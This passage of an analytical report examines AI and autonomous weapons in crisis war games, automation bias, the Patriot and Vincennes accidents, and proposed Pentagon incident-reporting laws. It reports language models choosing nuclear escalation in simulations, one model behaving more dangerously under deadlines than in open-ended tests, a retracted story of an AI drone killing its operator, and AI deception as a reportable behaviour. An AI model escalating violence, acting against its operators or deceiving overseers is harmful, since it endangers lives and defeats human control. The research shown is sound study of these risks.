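Wong also led the best-known game about autonomous weapons and accidental escalation, which she, John Yurchak and colleagues describe in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, so setting the mix of human and machine decisions was one of their moves.

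The fighting escalated until it killed people, although the researchers had speculated that robots might destroy only one another while nobody much cared. The first deaths sharply raised the tension, and Wong told RAND's interviewer that it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. Wong and colleagues attributed this inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed.

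The players also used the autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. A threat is more believable if the person making it can no longer call it off. An experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites in his work on nuclear crises, suggests that automating nuclear threats may make them more credible in the same way. But an opponent can't see a setting in a weapon's software the way a driver can see a discarded steering wheel, and a player who doesn't know that the enemy has given up control may push too far.

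Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may be better than unmanned ones at deterring an attack, probably because attacking them means killing people. They also found that replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones might not look like a weaker commitment to defend an ally. Together, these findings are a problem for the United States, because an ally could feel just as safe after American crews left while the enemy felt less deterred.

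Machines would probably also be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, a contributing author, developed this point in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), an article about the United States and Russia. A commander may slow an attack to offer time for talks, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the pause as a chance to advance.

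Laird gave three other routes to escalation:

- A state that fears a sudden attack by fast machines has a reason to strike first.
- Fighting may outrun political decisions, so that leaders lose control of it.
- Russia may mistake an ordinary campaign for an attack on its nuclear forces.

His example of the last is a NATO swarm that suppresses air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad during a war in the Baltics. NATO wants to drive out an invading army, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow may think it has to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them, even though every machine works as intended.

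Wong and colleagues called their report exploratory and asked for more games with other scenarios, as well as studies of whether particular weapons and tactics are prone to cause escalation. The game can't be used to estimate how often such a crisis would escalate out of control. Forces like these also did not exist in 2020, so the people running the game had to assume how the machines would behave. If they assumed fast and rigid responses, some of the escalation followed from that assumption. The game is good evidence that experienced people can lose control of such a conflict, but much weaker evidence that real machines would behave that way.

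RAND's summary of the study lists no sponsor, so it isn't clear whether the government paid for the best-known game in this field. As part of its work on the geopolitics of AGI, RAND has since run an exercise in which AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. RAND funds that work with its own income and private gifts, according to its *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

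### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can now have language models play the leaders in war games, which makes the games easier to repeat. The most detailed example, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

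On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. The actions came from a 30-step ladder that ran from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw descriptions of the steps but no numbers, so they had to judge which actions were more severe.

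Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or a disobedient officer. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Its opponent saw an attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate, as a government would if a rival's autonomous weapon malfunctioned.

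At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, though a full strategic nuclear attack was rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, and at most the models reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a time limit and lost all three with one. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games, but it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat by a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem much safer than it was.

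Later in the year, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reported a very different result. In its war games, AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without a demonstration. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

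League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Even so, a few peaceful games are enough to show that something differed from Payne's simulation. If the chance of nuclear use had been 95% in every game, then:

chance of three peaceful games in a row = 0.05³ = 0.000125

That is one in 8,000. A few games can't show which difference mattered. Payne's models chose from a menu, while League and Dawson's could write any move, and League and Dawson say they don't know whether the menu or the lack of a set goal made their first games calmer. The menu is a plausible cause. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research that language models are not robust when they choose from lists of options.

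The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie think the models learned to escalate from their training data, which contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about stepping back from a war. League and Dawson suspect that the objective of the game led the models to escalate. Every game in Payne's tournament ended with a winner, 86% of them by a knockout, which fits their suspicion because a player in such a contest has little reason to settle for a draw.

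For governments, the objective is the more useful explanation to test, because an armed force can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon but cannot easily change what a model has learned. League and Dawson's first two games are also little reassurance. A military staff that asks an AI system for advice will nearly always give it an objective, so the third game, which included the nuclear strikes, is probably closest to real use.

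The language of a prompt may also affect how models respond. All of Payne's games were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether asking in Japanese makes models more restrained, on the theory that Japanese texts carry different associations with nuclear weapons. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark that is simpler than a game and asks models to respond to written scenarios about nuclear policy. It describes the benchmark as joint work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The company says that AI should not make nuclear decisions, and notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of those decisions.

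*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) takes the most restrictive view. Matlin argues that no game with language models in it should inform plans, doctrine or crisis response unless its makers have an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the game is safe for that use. The problem is worst when a model is also the umpire. Language models then decide both what each side attempts and what happens as a result, so the umpire's rulings can worsen a crisis even if neither player tries to escalate it. Matlin would still use games to find out how AI advisers fail. This distinction is sensible because one game is enough to show that an adviser can behave dangerously, even though many games without such behavior would not rule it out.

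None of these studies is clearly government-funded. Payne works at a British university, and Scale AI is a company. Governments may well be running similar games in secret, but the public evidence on how language models handle a nuclear crisis has come mainly from universities, companies and think tanks.

### Models compared with people

Payne's results would be less worrying if human players behaved the same way, and two studies from 2024 began to address whether they do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models play several countries at once and scored how escalatory their actions were. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison.

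*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how national security experts and language models played the same two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or simply to state what the team would do. The simulated discussions were poor, with little real interaction between the players.

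Payne summarises this study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. This overstates the result, which was that models can be more aggressive, depending on the scenario. Readers could therefore easily conclude from the two papers that AI is generally more warlike than people, which nobody has established.

A cautious AI can also be dangerous. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a war game in which a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one run by AI. The team backed down against the human council, but against the AI it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held island groups near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion. NSI thought this was partly because the human council seemed more willing to fight, while the AI's signals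 suggested it would go to great lengths to avoid a confrontation. The AI also failed to answer some of the questions people asked it.

This was one comparison, and a team that plays twice may act differently the second time for many reasons. Still, it helps balance studies that only count how often a model escalates, because a model that never escalates could invite an attack.

### Automation bias

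In most plans for military AI, a person approves or can stop the machine's decisions. That protection depends on the person noticing when the machine is wrong. Automation bias can lead an operator to follow a bad recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Operators have trusted faulty systems in real wars, sometimes with fatal results.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) described a war game in which he and other players acted as senior Chinese commanders. They had to decide whether to recommend an AI defence system that could choose a response to an American attack faster than any person. The system was 95% accurate in tests and had never been used in combat. They decided to use it but to require a human order before it fired. In hindsight, Keating thought even this had not been cautious enough.

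The figure of 95% is easy to misunderstand. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time about both attacks and harmless approaches, and that one approach in 100 is a real attack. Out of 10,000 approaches, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are harmless:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Five out of six alarms would be false. An operator who remembers only that the system is "95% accurate" may approve a strike that the evidence doesn't support, and requiring a human order does little good if the person giving it makes this mistake. During a crisis, real attacks may be a larger share of approaches, which makes each alarm more credible, but a mistaken strike would also do the most harm then.

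### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries whose AI industries ranged from small to very large. Much of the earlier research had used pilots or other narrow groups.

Respondents first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile on their own. Some then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as having had more or less training and testing. A control group received no advice. Everyone could then change their answer.

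This design separates several things that are easily confused. Some people change their minds even without advice, so the control group is needed to measure the effect of the advice itself:

effect of AI advice = share who switch after AI advice − share who switch without advice

The human analyst is included for a similar reason. If people follow a person's recommendation just as readily as a machine's, they may be deferring to advice in general rather than to machines. Switching answers is a bias only when the advice is wrong, since someone who abandons a bad answer for a good one has used the machine sensibly.

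People with the least experience of AI tended to trust the algorithm slightly too little. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own answers and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

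The experiment gives some reason to think that a short introductory course on AI could make operators worse supervisors than no course, but it doesn't quite establish this. The researchers assigned the advice at random, but they could only measure how much people already knew about AI. Those who knew a little may have differed from the others in age, education or enthusiasm for technology. An armed force could settle the question fairly cheaply by randomly assigning operators to courses of different lengths and then testing them.

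The study appears to have received US defence funding from the Air Force's basic research office and the Minerva programme, which the Pentagon has since closed. If so, it is one of the clearest examples of government-funded research producing a result that trainers can use.

### Do soldiers behave like the public?

Horowitz and Kahn chose ordinary adults because experts' training could influence their answers and differs between countries, which would make international comparisons harder. This is a reasonable choice for a study of basic human tendencies, but it is less satisfactory for predicting what a missile crew will do. Training could teach a crew to check a machine's advice, or to follow procedure and trust the equipment.

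NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game about a conflict between NATO and Russia in the Arctic, in which an AI system played the adversary. The game was held for defence attachés, the officials who represent their armed forces at embassies. NSI wanted to find out whether the AI could pursue consistent goals over several turns, combine military with other kinds of pressure, respect limits on escalation and seem realistic to experts. The attachés were there to help evaluate the AI, so the game did not test how well they would supervise such a system.

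CSIS came closer to combining expert players with a proper experiment. For *Algorithmic Stability*, it ran a series of crisis games in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly assigned them to conditions in which they knew more or less about how thoroughly a rival great power had adopted AI. The researchers could then learn about the effect of that knowledge by comparing the groups, which is not possible in most war games.

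### Showing what is possible and measuring how much

A war game can show how escalation might happen. The players in RAND's game found a route from robot skirmishes to human deaths that its designers had doubted. Planners can study that route even though they don't know how likely it is. A randomised experiment estimates the size of an effect, but only by reducing a crisis to a decision a person can make in a few minutes.

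The two methods also differ greatly in how many observations they produce. If researchers compare two groups of equal size, and roughly half of each group makes a certain choice, the margin of error on the difference between them is approximately:

margin of error = 1.4 ÷ √(number in each group)

The margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group, but about 44 points with ten games of each kind, so researchers could miss even a very large effect. Few organisers can run more than ten games with senior officials. Counting each turn as a separate observation doesn't solve the problem, because what happens on one turn affects the next. For most purposes, Payne's 329 turns from 21 games count as only 21 observations.

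League and Dawson make a similar complaint about games that their designers call "analytic", meaning built to test a hypothesis. Most of the games they reviewed had too few runs and baselines and lacked adequate tests of whether their results could be due to chance. Human players also vary in background, mood and tiredness, and designers can't control for all of these differences.

Researchers could sensibly use war games to discover a mechanism and then experiments to measure it. For example, RAND's players treated an autonomous setting as a signal of resolve. To measure this effect, an experimenter could give a thousand people a description of a crisis, tell half of them that the enemy has handed control to its machines, and compare how willing each half is to back down.

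### When nothing is at stake

Critics doubt that war-game players and survey respondents behave as they would in a real crisis, because players know that nobody will die and respondents may not be paying attention. Some of the designers at least partly agree. League and Dawson write that games give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. People who have set aside a day to play don't want to spend it waiting, whereas a real government may decide to do nothing for a week. A game could therefore exaggerate how quickly a crisis escalates.

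Designers have replied that the point of the games is to learn how people reason. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a game is probably more realistic than a survey because players face the consequences of their earlier decisions. A game is valuable because it shows how and why players decide, for example which intelligence they ignore or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. The discussion after the game is essential because players explain their decisions then.

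*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that abstract nuclear games between language models offer limited insight into real escalation. It favours detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, that draw on military doctrine, historical cases and games with human players. Even for these scenarios, the stated goal is exploration rather than prediction.

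These replies are convincing as long as people use the results that way, but they don't answer criticism of a claim such as "AI players use nuclear weapons 95% of the time", which readers will naturally take as a prediction.

Experiments have a better defence, because a study can be unrealistic and still measure a difference correctly. Suppose that the lack of real stakes makes everyone b points more likely to attack. If A and C are the true rates with and without AI advice, then:

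measured difference = (A + b) − (C + b) = A − C

When two groups are compared, the error from the lack of real stakes cancels out only if it affects both equally, and for automation bias there is reason to doubt that it does. Horowitz and Kahn discuss research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions become more serious. If that holds in war, a survey will overstate how far operators would follow a machine. But operators in a real command post may be exhausted and have only seconds to decide, which could easily make them rely on it more. Because the direction of the error is unknown, Horowitz and Kahn's result is safer as a guide to who is at risk of automation bias than as an estimate of how often it will occur.

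Researchers can run a language model through a war game hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, which was supposed to make war games more scientific. Using models solves the problem of cost but not of realism. A model has no career, city or family to lose, and adding a sentence to its instructions can remove its restraint. Payne agrees with League and Dawson that AI players have to be calibrated, which for Payne means checking them against known patterns of human reasoning. That requires more of the expensive games with experienced people that the models were meant to replace.

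## Accident records and incident reporting

Investigators reconstruct an accident from radar recordings, software logs and interviews, then ask which of its causes are still present in other weapons. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is especially useful to study because its errors killed people during a war and several official bodies tried to explain them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

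A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computers classify each object in the air and display it as an icon on the operators' screen. According to MIT Technology Review, the battery also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. In automatic mode, the battery is an autonomous weapon system because it can select a target and fire unless an operator stops it.

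During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot attacked the battery's radar.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Britain's defence ministry published the findings of its inquiry in 2004 and described a chain of causes:

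- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles in general, not just the threats Iraq was likely to pose, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado did not answer the identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters.
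- The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

Both men in the Tornado died. On 2 April, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the system shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Public accounts differ on whether anyone approved the launch. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and that the system fired at once because it was in automatic mode. The AI Incident Database, a private collection of cases, lists the event under a title that refers to "approval to fire".

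### What the investigators found

The Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying asked the Defense Science Board to investigate, and the board formed a task force that worked from August 2003 to June 2004. According to SpaceNews, the task force's full report is classified, but the board posted a summary on its website. Outsiders can therefore read the conclusions but can't check most of the evidence.

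The board called the Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success" but found three main weaknesses behind the shootdowns. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly. Batteries did not share a good common picture of the airspace. The system was too automatic for this war, because its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks that Iraq was unlikely to launch. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

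In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, the board wrote that poor identification was "not exactly a surprise" and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Phillip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot crews would have shot down friendly planes in earlier tests if they had been using real missiles. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of friendly fire in the early 1990s.

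The Army separately asked for a study of the human causes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for many years, led much of this work. He found that the Army had automated the job without working out how that would affect the people supervising it. Crews had to watch a screen for hours and then correct the machine within seconds, which people do poorly, as experiments on automation bias also suggest. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

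Hawley returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017). The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement, but Hawley's work shows that operators also need enough skill to disagree with the computer and enough time to do so.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used.

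Aegis correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain believed he was facing an Iranian fighter. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long, because in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, which did not fire back, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

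The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their computers, while the Vincennes crew misread what their computer correctly showed. More human control might have prevented the loss of the Tornado, but it is not clear that it would have prevented the loss of the airliner. Investigators who studied only one of these cases could easily recommend a change that makes the other kind of accident more likely.

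### Are accidents like these unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents because they are complex and "tightly coupled". Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can fail and may make people less careful.

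The Tornado case shows how several small faults can combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer misclassifies one friendly flight in 100, identification fails on one in 100, and the crew misses one such error in 100. If these failures are independent:

chance of a shootdown = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

If the crew always trusts the computer, the last safeguard is gone and the chance of a shootdown rises to 1 in 10,000 per flight. The coalition flew about 41,400 sorties, or individual flights, in the main phase of the war, according to the US Air Force. Over that many flights, the expected number of shootdowns would be about four, compared with 0.04 if the safeguard were in place.

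Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants in the 1980s and found that some organisations ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. These organisations trained constantly, investigated small errors, checked one another's work and let junior staff stop an operation that looked unsafe.

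The US Navy's submarine safety programme is good evidence that strict checks can reduce accidents. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced strict checks on design, materials and repairs. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21 more by now, but it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not gone through the full certification. Better technology and changes in the size of the fleet explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

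The Patriot case also supports the optimists more than it may seem to, because testers had seen the danger years earlier and the Army could have loaded the codes, changed the criteria and trained its crews differently. But a preventable accident may still be likely if organisations routinely ignore warnings. The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tests the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to favour the optimists but found many near misses and strong pressure to play them down.

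Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation has not had its accident yet, and the optimists can say that any organisation that had an accident was not disciplined enough. The cases best support a view between the two. Disciplined forces can probably keep accidents rare with a weapon they know well, in conditions where they practise often. Perrow's argument is more convincing for the first days of a war between two automated forces, because neither side can rehearse with the other's machines and each will be trying to make them fail.

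### Why a count is not a rate

A list of accidents cannot show how dangerous a weapon is unless readers also know how often it had a chance to go wrong:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ number of opportunities for an accident

If one army reports three accidents in 100 uses and another reports 30 in 100,000, the second has ten times as many accidents but a rate 100 times lower.

The Patriot's record is unusual because the public can work out a rate. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that friendly fire made up 18% of the system's engagements in the war. The figure matches two friendly aircraft among 11 targets, including the nine missiles:

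2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

Dividing by friendly flights gives a very different answer:

2 ÷ 41,400 ≈ 1 in 20,700

Both figures are correct. The first is the share of the Patriot's targets that were friendly, and the second is closer to a pilot's risk on one flight. Neither measures the risk each time an aircraft passed a Patriot battery. Many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several, and the Defense Science Board thought there could have been millions of these encounters. The second figure makes the Patriot look safer, so officials defending the system and its critics could quote different figures.

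The numbers are also very small. With two mistakes in 11 engagements, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying error rate is about 2% to 52%, so even the best-documented case has too few engagements to predict whether another war would bring one wrong engagement in 50 or one in two.

Outsiders usually lack even this much information about newer weapons. Armed forces rarely publish how often they use a weapon in automatic mode, how many possible targets it evaluates or how many shots an operator stops, because an enemy could use the information. Drone crashes are a partial exception. Craig Whitlock of The Washington Post reported in 2014 that more than 400 large American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001. The US Air Force also publishes flight hours, so analysts can calculate a crash rate for its aircraft. But people flew most of those drones by remote control,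 and the causes included bad weather, mechanical faults and pilot error, so the crash rate is weak evidence of how often software would select the wrong target.

Tests can supply the missing number of uses, but a test range is not a war.

### Recent failures and the evidence for them

The best recent evidence comes from official investigations. In December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook returning American fighters for enemy missiles over the Red Sea and shot one down. Both aviators ejected and survived. In a redacted investigation released a year later, the Navy blamed training and coordination as well as technical problems. Because people decided to fire, the case is better evidence of how crews use automated systems than of how machines act alone, but its causes were similar to those of the 2003 incidents.

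Some accidents in tests of autonomous boats were recorded on video. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one Navy drone boat had stalled off California and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Both accidents clearly happened, but neither involved a decision to attack, and Reuters relied partly on unnamed sources for the causes.

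Testimony from Israeli intelligence officers is harder to assess. In April 2024, the magazine +972 quoted six unnamed officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said a check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases, and officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' accounts are more credible because they are consistent, but nobody outside the military has been able to examine the check behind the 10% figure. Lavender recommended targets to people, so it was not an autonomous weapon system.

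The evidence for the most famous supposed attack by an autonomous weapon is weak. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news stories reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel did not establish that the drones were in autonomous mode or that they killed anyone, and it did not describe a malfunction.

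At least one well-known report of an AI accident describes an event that did not happen. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator to stop him interfering with its mission. He later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment.

Public evidence is much better on older automated weapons than on learning systems that select their own targets. Secrecy could explain the difference, and so could the short time the learning systems have been in use.

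### The OECD monitor

The OECD started its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor collects news stories from around the world and uses software, including language models, to find reports of harm from AI and group those about the same event. The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have done so. In 2025 it proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, so that countries could record incidents in a compatible way.

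The OECD's monitor covers many countries at low cost, and its results are public. But because it relies on press coverage, its total can rise even if AI has not become less safe. The OECD's definition also includes harm from deliberate use, such as fraud with faked voices, so the total includes events that engineers would not call accidents. Military accidents are especially likely to be missing, because journalists seldom learn of events such as a drone briefly tracking the wrong vehicle at a closed base.

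Private databases have the same problem, and their entries vary in quality. The AI Incident Database includes both Patriot shootdowns, with press coverage such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The database's title for the Tornado case attributes the missile to the US Air Force, although the Army operates the Patriot. The Patriot's software in 2003 followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so the editors of another database might reasonably leave both cases out.

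### Proposals for a Pentagon record

In 2026 several members of Congress proposed that the Pentagon keep its own record. The most detailed plan is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The best summary of the Senate version is the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which reports that the committee mostly followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's Senate text is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would instead put the duty to report on AI companies.

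| Text | What it would create | What people would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | A reporting programme for the whole department | Unintended harm, behaviour outside approved limits, seriously degraded performance, near misses and exploitable weaknesses |
| Senate committee | An incident repository | System failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Kelly | An incident repository modelled on aviation safety reporting | Malfunctions, unintended behaviour, wrong choices of target and failures between operator and machine |
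| Gillibrand | A reporting clause in contracts with suppliers of frontier AI models | Stolen or altered models, security weaknesses and worrying behaviour |

The House plan has the strongest rules for what happens after a problem is reported. An official would decide whether each problem needed a response locally, across a programme or throughout the department. For department-wide responses, the Pentagon would have to write a correction plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex.

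Kelly's bill is better suited to weapons than the House text. It explicitly covers autonomous weapon systems, so the Patriot of 2003 would clearly qualify, whereas under the House text people could dispute whether its software was AI. The bill also requires a report when a system selects a target that the commander did not intend, even if nobody fires, so a mistake would be recorded even when an operator cancels the shot. But Congress would learn about trends only in classified briefings, held at least twice a year, so outside researchers would probably see less than under the House plan.

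Gillibrand's bill would give companies 72 hours to report theft, foreign espionage, compromised supply chains or data tampering, and seven days to report security weaknesses or AI behaviour such as deception and unauthorised autonomous action. These reports would help with faults that a supplier finds before soldiers do, but would miss many battlefield failures. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described another proposal for reports from large AI contractors, this one with support from both parties.

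Neither the House text nor Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to record how often it uses each system. The House plan would require a count of reports. Kelly's bill would also give Congress a regular summary of the autonomous weapons in development or in service, but ten weapons in storage and ten in daily combat would look the same in that summary. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a sentence that requires each system's hours of operation and number of engagements, in a classified annex if necessary.

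The proposals had not become law by 8 December 2026. The House committee kept the reporting programme in its version of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk. In July a motion to take up the Senate's bill failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December the House committee released what Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, calls the final version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released texts that day and still had differences to settle.

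### Getting people to report their own mistakes

Incident reporting depends on people who may have good reasons to keep quiet. An operator may fear punishment, a commander may want a promotion, and a contractor may want the next contract. Officials may want to protect a weapon's reputation. According to CBS News, the Pentagon did not admit until 2001 that the Patriot had failed in the 1991 Gulf War.

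Silence can make the worse unit look safer:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that people report

Suppose one unit has 40 near misses and reports 90% of them, while another has 100 and reports 20%. The first sends in 36 reports and the second 20. A general who punishes units for filing many reports would punish the safer and more honest unit, which would probably report fewer of its near misses the next year.

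Civil aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

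In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports against the people who wrote them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

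The House plan includes part of this. It would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith, but only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". If investigators found the same mistake in a software log, they could apparently still discipline the person who reported it. The secretary of defense would choose the official who receives the reports, and the text does not require that official to be independent of the people who buy and command the weapons. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to follow the aviation model "to the extent practicable", so the protection could be strong or very weak.

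Even a good voluntary reporting system would not produce reliable incident rates. NASA warns users of its aviation data that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common the problem is. The data are most useful for finding hazards that nobody had noticed. To calculate rates, a military would need automatic logs of events such as every target a weapon selected and every shot an operator cancelled. Kelly's bill would require weapons to keep much of this information where practicable. An auditor could then compare the logs with the reports and estimate how many mistakes people had not reported.

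## Testing weapons and AI models for failure

Testers decide how many times to run a weapon system and watch every run, so unlike most people who compile accident records, they know how often it ran. They can use the number of failures to estimate how often the weapon will fail later. The calculation is simple, but it assumes conditions that seldom hold in a war.

### What a clean test record proves

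Suppose a drone has to tell military trucks from civilian ones and makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true chance of a mistake is p each time, then:

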